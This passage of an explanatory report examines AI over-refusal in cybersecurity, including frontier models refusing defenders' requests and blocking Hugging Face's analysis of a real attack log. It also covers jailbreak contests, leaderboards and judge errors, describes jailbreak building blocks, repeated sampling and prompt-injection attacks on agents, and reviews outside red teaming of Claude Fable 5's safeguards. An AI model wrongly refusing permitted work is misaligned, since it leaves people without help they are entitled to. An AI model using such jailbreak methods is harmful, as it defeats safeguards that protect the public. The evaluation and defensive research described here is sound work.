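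The count of refusals is uncertain. A program counted them by searching for stock phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially harmful", so it could mistake a helpful answer with a warning for a refusal. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had flagged half of them, and the researchers considered 35% to be refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but their agreement figures imply that the program also missed about five refusals among the 100 responses it left unflagged. If it missed the same share in the full set, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the false alarms.

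Some of the refusals may not have been mistakes. Campbell and colleagues treat every request as legitimate because it came from a defender. But one of their examples asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team, and some developers' policies would restrict that no matter who asked. The set also contains no requests from attackers, while Scale's 1,849 prompts are all misuse requests, so neither set can show whether the model that refused the fewest defenders would also have helped the most criminals.

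All three models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high rate is consistent with its rank in FORTRESS. But GPT-4o refused only 1.6% of the FORTRESS counterparts, compared with 10.2% of the students' requests. The subjects and counting methods differ, but the gap fits the suspicion that the FORTRESS counterparts are too easy.

### Irregular's five properties

If a model can't trust what users say about themselves, it could judge only what they ask for. Irregular, the cyber testing firm, proposed a way to do this in February 2026, with some funding from UK AISI. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates each request on five properties and ignores its stated purpose.

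| Property | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user meant harm | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | A novice's to that of someone with ten years' experience |
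| Defensive benefit | How far the answer would improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

A model that scans a private codebase for security flaws makes a minimal contribution to an attack. Its contribution becomes meaningful if it also writes working exploits for the flaws, and close to full if it then finds targets and attacks them. Linder and colleagues also compare two nearly identical requests to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Established lists of attack techniques put both in the same class. Irregular's experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as riskier, harder and rarer, because antivirus software would probably catch misuse on Windows and detection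 on the network device is weaker.

Linder and colleagues' main evidence that current models judge badly is a pair of requests that both ask the model to use cloud credentials to find and download files that seem to hold passwords, then delete the logs. Three frontier models refused the version whose preamble declared a malicious purpose and complied with the other. The experts rated the task as medium risk with limited defensive benefit. A model would refuse both versions under a strict policy that Linder and colleagues sketch, which allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit.

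The models helped too readily in this case and often refused too readily in the competition. In both cases they gave too much weight to what users said about their purpose. An attacker can leave out the malicious preamble, while an honest student who mentions the competition makes a refusal more likely.

The framework doesn't set a threshold for refusing requests. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. Linder and colleagues had experts rate the prompts and leave open how a safeguard would rate them automatically. The experts sometimes disagreed, especially about how often honest users make a given request, which should be estimated from usage data. Rating each request separately also misses attackers who split a task into harmless-looking pieces.

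### A million requests

How often honest users ask matters because they vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives a million cybersecurity requests and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its safeguard blocks 95% of the malicious requests and only 2% of the rest. It stops 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so the share of blocks that are correct is

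$$\frac{950}{950 + 19{,}980} = \frac{950}{20{,}930} \approx 4.5\%$$

Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of malicious requests and 2% of benign ones. On a paired test with 500 adversarial and 500 benign prompts, it would block 475 of the first and 10 of the second, so 98% of its blocks would be correct. If only one in 1,000 real requests were malicious, the same error rates would mean that more than 95% of the people it blocked had done nothing wrong. A paired set can therefore measure the two error rates, but a developer also needs to estimate how much of its real traffic is malicious to know what share of blocks will be mistaken.

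In this example, half of the safeguard's blocks would be correct only if it blocked fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. If it refused legitimate users at the competition's 12.2% rate, it would block about 122,000 of them, and fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct.

The safeguard can be worth having even though most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. It blocks about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if stopping one malicious request does more good than 21 wrongful refusals do harm. Tightening it is a separate decision. If a stricter setting blocked 99% of malicious requests and 10% of legitimate ones, it would stop 40 more malicious requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones, or about 2,000 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. A developer could reasonably accept the original setting but reject the stricter one.

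### How much over-refusal to accept

The case for accepting a lot of over-refusal is strongest where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Wrongly refusing 2,000 biology students is justified if it also blocks one request that might have helped someone start an epidemic. Linder and colleagues point out that a few cyberattacks do a disproportionate share of the damage, while the benefits of helping defenders build up across many users. An average over all malicious requests can obscure the few that justify the safeguard. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it accepted a large safety margin for Claude Fable 5.

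Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a Safety Index with a preference of this kind. The testing company's index combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its rate of answering harmless ones, across five tests that include a version of FORTRESS, and gives refusals more weight. The company justifies this weighting on the grounds that the tests are limited, for now, to harms that almost everyone condemns. In a simple weighted average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would still score 67 out of 100.

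The best example for the opposing view came in July 2026, when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use a language model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Fortune (2026), it did not name the American model it had tried. Log analysis had drawn no refusals in the student competition, but a safeguard that generally allows a task can still block it when the material comes from a real attack.

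AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that American guardrails would drive customers to Chinese competitors. Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group, argues in *The safety penalty* that defenders now put up with restrictions without getting a better model in return. Bianco grants that frontier models were far enough ahead a few months earlier to justify the friction, but says open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback. Hugging Face also advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

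The two sides disagree partly about whether a refusal prevents anything. The invented example assumes that none of the 950 blocked requests succeeds elsewhere. If nine in ten of those attackers got equally good help from another model, the safeguard would prevent only 95 successes, with about 210 wrongful refusals for each one instead of 21. FORTRESS suggests that in 2025 one strict model gave little protection while permissive ones were available. Knight and colleagues calculated a risk score of 89.0 for an attacker who could pick the most harmful answer to each prompt from all 26 models, compared with 14.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

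As with Scale's misuse prompts, the argument is weaker for the hardest attacks and for expert biology, where an attacker who switches to a more permissive model may get worse help. A permissive alternative also reduces the harm of over-refusal for defenders who can use it. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch, and it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A small company without those resources might have had to read the log by hand.

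Developers could avoid some of these wrongful refusals without helping more attackers if they knew who was asking. Linder and colleagues suggest giving users more freedom as they verify their identity, and Campbell wants authorisation to come from the system around the model instead of from a sentence in the prompt. Such checks would matter most for automated defenders, because an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request and may report that it has finished while leaving a system exposed. Companies would have to enrol in advance, because a team responding to an attack has no time to wait for a developer to check its credentials.

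## Prize contests, public rankings and what an attack success rate means

Most commercial red teaming results go only to the customer who paid for them. Public contests and rankings let everyone else compare models, but their percentages are easy to misread. An attack success rate of 1.4% can mean that an attacker will probably break the model within an afternoon, or that the model hardly ever fails and an unreliable judge counted some failed attacks as successes.

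### Gray Swan's Arena

The contests in Gray Swan's Arena supply the firm with attacks for its other tests and with testers for its private work. The first, in September 2024, offered $40,000 in bounties, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The firm has since run 18 more and paid over $1 million in prizes.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024, when most AI applications were chatbots, contestants could jailbreak every vendor's models fairly easily. They often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever contestants usually succeeded within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

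Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with contestants using prompt injections to attack agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, so some of the developers whose models Gray Swan tests also help pay for its contests.

Fredrikson says that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community grew to about 15,000 members on the chat service Discord, and Fredrikson says it would have shrunk if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged. The new Arena has training certificates and practice challenges for beginners, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in any subject could become fairly competent without years of experience.

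Gray Swan advertises a community of 23,000 researchers, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people can break a current model. In a contest in November 2026, Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. These people produced 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. The number of people who broke a model is more useful than the size of the community to anyone hiring from it.

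Gray Swan also runs private arenas for frontier developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards, which the public Arena doesn't offer. Developers who buy private tests receive transcripts, severity judgments and the raw data on every attempt, so they can recalculate a success rate under different rules, which readers of a public ranking usually can't do.

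### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan uses attacks from the contests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of tests) in early December 2026. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Both include single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and both give the chance of a break within one attempt. These are the results for three models released in November:

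| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking how dangerous the requests are or how strong the attacks are.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in some of the results. On December 2 it added prompt injection scores for a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron that carries the name of the firm's own product, Cygnet.

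### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

The non-profit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that uses a different measure. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Some carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap in a document for the model to fill. Others add a persona, disguise the text or follow up on the first answer. Software combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer chose the combinations for another 500.

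Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, using the same threshold, and then on the domain's full set of 72, where an attack had to succeed at least 75% of the time.

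| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

The expert's guidance raised the share of attacks that became universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. This is good evidence that a skilled person can make an automated search far more productive. The expert-guided attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently instead of finding new ones.

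The dollar figures depend on how FAR.AI calculates them. The $58 and $278 figures are the total spent on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, confirms that it is reliable and gains little from near-copies. For that attacker, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they show which model is harder to break but not what a criminal would pay.

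The exception is biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either of the weaker models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. Even the expert-guided attacks included no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by this method would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. The estimate uses a standard rule for events that have not yet happened. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 random attacks would all fail is about 5%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attacks work, which means an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The bound depends on the size of the test, so if 10,000 attacks had all failed,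 it would have been about ten times as high for the same models. An attacker could also get lucky and pay less than the average.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. UK AISI's testers did break GPT-5.6, so its clean result here doesn't mean it is secure against skilled attackers.

UK AISI has also measured difficulty by how long experts take to jailbreak a model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Measuring time accounts for attackers who learn as they go, but the result depends on who is attacking. A dollar estimate from a fixed set of attacks is easier to repeat.

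### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker who fails once can try again, at least until the developer closes the account. If each attempt has the same chance of success, $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all of them fail. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical misuse, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.986^{100}$, or about 24%. The attacker would therefore succeed about 76% of the time. For Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, the chance of success reaches about 95% after only 50 attempts.

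These estimates are too high if some requests are harder than others. An average of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of success, or that a few requests often succeed and the rest never do. Extra attempts at a request that never succeeds are useless, and extra attempts at an easy one soon stop making a difference. The following invented cases all have the same average for a single attempt:

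| How the chance varies between requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% for every request | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 2.7% for half, 0.1% for the other half | 1.4% | 12% | 52% |
| 14% for one in ten, zero for the rest | 1.4% | 8% | 10% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this effect in two Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature, because many requests that almost never succeeded at low temperatures had a small chance of succeeding at higher ones. Two models with the same published rate could therefore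 differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker.

Repeating a request is sometimes enough to get a harmful answer from a current model. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 most technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

The formula can also give too low an estimate, because a published rate averages strong attacks with weak ones, while a real attacker can drop the weak ones and learn from each refusal. To estimate the risk from a persistent attacker, a customer should ask for the share of requests that testers got the model to fulfill within 10 attempts and within 100, measured directly.

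### How judge errors distort low rates

Suppose a judge model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. These error rates are illustrative and don't describe Gray Swan's judge. If the true violation rate is $t$, the observed rate will be $0.90t + 0.01(1-t)$. For an observed rate of 1.4%, the true rate is

$$t = \frac{0.014-0.01}{0.90-0.01} \approx 0.0045$$

or about 0.45%, less than a third of the observed rate. Out of 1,000 answers, four or five would be real violations. The judge would catch about four of them and also flag about ten safe answers, so most of the violations it recorded would be mistakes.

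Correcting for the same errors has little effect on higher rates. The 44% that Scale reported for the leading open-weight model on its cyber prompts would become 48%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on chemical misuse would become 5.3%. Neon's true rate would then be almost 12 times Astra's, rather than four times as in the published figures, so judge errors can hide a difference between models as well as create one.

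The result depends heavily on how often the judge flags safe answers by mistake. If it flagged 0.5% of them instead of 1%, Astra's true rate would be about 1%. A check of 100 safe answers couldn't tell those two error rates apart, because it would probably find no more than two mistakes either way. A vendor that publishes rates this low needs to check its judge on thousands of safe answers.

FAR.AI tested its judge, which combines three scores from GPT-5.4 mini, against 600 answers that its own red teamers had labelled. The judge agreed with them 89.0% of the time. It missed 23.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers. A model that never failed would therefore get an attack success rate of about 2.3%, so the judge couldn't measure a rate as low as 1.4%. False alarms matter much less on FAR.AI's leaderboard, where a jailbreak has to succeed on 75% of requests.

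Missed violations are a bigger problem there. A jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% mark. In biology, where the judge missed a third of violations, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. FAR.AI may therefore have missed universal biology jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini.

There are also signs that the biology safeguards are stronger. Both companies' systems blocked more than 80% of undisguised biology requests before the model could answer, but neither blocked any cyber requests. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so clearing the 75% mark was possible. The judge's miss rate in biology is based on only 60 violations, and the judge may be better at recognising the most blatant ones. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than a similar result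 in cyber would be, because the judge missed only 11% of cyber violations.

FAR.AI's human labels are also imperfect. The five people who made them were experts in red teaming, not in chemistry or biology. When a label differed from the judge's, FAR.AI had people review the answer again without seeing either verdict, and 18 of the 84 disputed labels changed to match the judge's. It did not review answers where the judge and the first labeller agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain. Specialists might not have settled every case either, because the experts who reviewed FAR.AI's requests partly disagreed about which chemistry and explosives requests were realistic and harmful.

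### Eight judges, one set of answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the reported success rate. The researchers ran an automated attack on two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had eight automated judges grade all 1,040 answers. One of the researchers also labelled every answer and found violations in 4.2% of Llama 2's answers and 5.0% of Llama 3's. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

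All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but most of those 928 were plainly safe. The judges split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 violations the researcher identified. Simple agreement is a misleading measure when violations are rare, because a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with the researcher 95% of the time.

Wan and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the judges, GPT-4o with written criteria for harm scored highest, at 0.81, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored lowest, at 0.21.

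Two of the judges disagreed about which model was safer:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer because it missed 14 harmful answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool made the model look less safe because it flagged 32 refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Flagging a refusal is like marking down the tutor in the homework example for writing "I can't give you the answer".

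The attack success rate also depends on the score at which an answer counts as a violation. When one judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as violations and 1.3% if only 5s did.

These models are old, and a single person supplied the human labels, so the study is not a guide to the best judges of 2026. But unstated standards are common. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

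A judge that is equally accurate overall on two models can still distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models actually fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. Because the judge misses more violations from one model and raises more false alarms on the other, it reports failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Vendors therefore need to publish the judge's error rates for each model.

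### What a clean result proves

A test that finds no violations can still miss a serious weakness. If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it passes all $n$ independent prompts in a test is $(1-p)^n$. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass a test of 299 only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass a test of 520 about 59% of the time. A tester would need a clean result on about 3,000 prompts to be equally confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

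In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that safety tests are informative about common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a failure rate that used to be one in 100,000. Even 100,000 prompts without a violation would do little to support the claim, because that result was fairly likely under the old rate too. Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence about such rare failures instead of testing more and more prompts.

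A single violation can be evidence of a lower failure rate. If a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five violations at the higher rate and two or three at the lower, so finding only one favours the lower rate.

Kaur's calculations also show why a high attack success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. If an attack breaks 90% of badly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones, its failure against a new model improves the odds that the model is well protected ninefold. If the attack also breaks 85% of well-protected models, its failure improves the odds by a factor of only 1.5. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks separated models very well in July, since 77% became universal jailbreaks for Grok and none did for Fable. They could stop separating models once every developer has trained against them.

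### Comparing rates from different tests

Researchers often compare success rates that count different things. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, while the older one had a single chance at the end of its search. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

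Repeating a request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

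Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that answered all ten helpfully could have looked unsafe.

The choice of attack can change a result just as much. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models. Direct requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 33.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for one jailbreak method.

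Success rates are hard to compare even between Gray Swan's own contests. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts during a contest with UK AISI, a rate of 3.4%, while the November 2026 contest had a rate of 2.8%. The models, goals and contestants had all changed, so the drop doesn't show how much safety improved. The November contest also counted each message as an attempt, so a successful ten-message jailbreak would produce a lower rate than if the whole conversation counted as one attempt. An attempt in the Hazard Tracker can be a whole multi-turn attack, so its percentages aren't comparable with the contest's.

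Rankings can agree even when their percentages aren't comparable. The security company F5 (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as FAR.AI had done in July. Wan and colleagues found that all eight judges rated one attack far more successful than another, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. Differences this large are likely to remain if the judge or prompts change. The 0.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on chemical misuse is too small to justify choosing Astra, since a slight difference in how the judge handles their answers could account for all of it.

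## What developers report about outside red teaming

Developers publish some of the outside testers' findings in system cards, the long documents they release with a model. A system card covers one model in more depth than a public ranking does, but the developer commissions many of the tests and decides what to include.

### The attacks on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both is more than 300 pages long, and about three of those pages describe outsiders' attempts to break Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

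Those safeguards have two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. Whether the system blocks the conversation depends on both results.

Anthropic gave testers a set of hacking tasks, from exploiting a software flaw to building ransomware. It chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were usually skilled enough to complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Many testers attacked a stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

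| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Gray Swan's public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
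| Gray Swan's private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five on another technique | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| ALICE | Stand-in | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
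| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks, no hours stated | No harmful answers to single-turn requests |

None of the 30 public jailbreaks worked for the unnamed partner, but within hours UK AISI built a new one that worked on single questions. Testing known jailbreaks shows whether a developer has dealt with them, but it is weak evidence about new ones.

UK AISI warned against treating its times as a measure of safeguard strength or comparing them with times from its tests of other models. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. It was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

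Anthropic cares most about long agentic tasks because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible. In its launch announcement, it therefore claimed only that the outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for these tasks so far. It added that UK AISI had made progress towards one.

Trajectory Labs' Firefox jailbreak shows that a developer can update its safeguards and still be vulnerable to a known attack. The firm developed the jailbreak on an earlier version and adapted it to the launch version in five days of work. Anthropic doesn't report whether it then fixed the weakness.

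### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can show

Anthropic gave the most prominence to the bounty's figure. Its announcement described Fable 5's classifiers and reported that a bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, contestants spent those hours attacking the stand-in for Fable 5. The figure is also an estimate. Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts and believed that they corresponded to something on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each. If each of the 2,000 submissions in the private bounty also took 36 seconds, contestants spent only about 20 hours attacking Fable 5 itself.

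Suppose that a universal jailbreak exists, that finding it takes $T$ hours on average, and that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. The chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is then

$$e^{-1000/T}$$

which is 5% when $T$ is about 334. A fruitless search of 1,000 hours is therefore good evidence that the average is above roughly 330 hours. At the $50 to $111 an hour that red teaming jobs advertise, 330 hours would cost between about $17,000 and $37,000, which a criminal gang could afford. By the same reasoning, 20 fruitless hours on Fable 5 only suggest that the average is above about seven hours.

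However, people without the necessary skill may find less in a thousand hours of searching than specialists find in two days. UK AISI's testers got further in days than the bounty's contestants did in all their attempts.

The bounty's rules also made attacks harder in some ways, because contestants could not rewind a conversation after a block and had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and it had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and have legitimate uses.

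In other ways the contestants had more freedom than a customer of an ordinary chatbot. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other models for help, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. They were also allowed to keep trying, whereas a real attacker risks losing their account.

The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as hourly paid work, partly to keep the testers engaged. Hourly pay probably produces more serious effort than a prize nobody wins, and it gives the developer a record of the hours worked.

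Anthropic expects its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak take enough time and resources that the company can detect and stop the attacker before the jailbreak is used at scale. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The results in the table don't measure how quickly that monitoring would catch an attacker.

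### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, even though it was not universal. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details.

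Anthropic argued afterwards that developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks call for action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for cyber jailbreaks. The draft that it published in July uses four criteria:

| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level, or speeds up experts significantly | Existing tools can already do the same |
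| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

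Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0, since every other model that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Comparing a jailbreak with what other models can do is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, because attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another. The comparison works poorly for judging the industry as a whole, because if a dozen models could all produce the same dangerous exploit, each developer could correctly report that its own jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

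The fourth criterion makes severity depend partly on publicity, so a jailbreak scores higher if a researcher publishes it than if they report it privately. Publication does make misuse more likely, but the rule also favours a developer that persuades researchers to stay quiet. A low discoverability score can also suddenly become outdated if someone else finds the same technique.

### Over-refusal in the Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 cards

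The card for Fable 5 reports that the model almost never refused harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. In Anthropic's tests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, it refused 0.01% of these prompts through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app, where it also had Anthropic's system prompt.

That rate doesn't measure the loss of access to the stronger model, which many users complained about. A request diverted to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic's early data showed diversions in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct diversions, so the share of sessions with a mistaken one must be smaller.

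An average over all users also doesn't show how badly the safeguards affected some of them. Anthropic set Fable 5 to divert most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so a biologist might have been diverted all day while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards.

Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model, came out on June 30. The clearest evidence of over-refusal in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 comes from an in-house test of the model as a coding agent. The test used 61 malicious requests and 61 that the model should help with, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the outer safeguards.

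| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |

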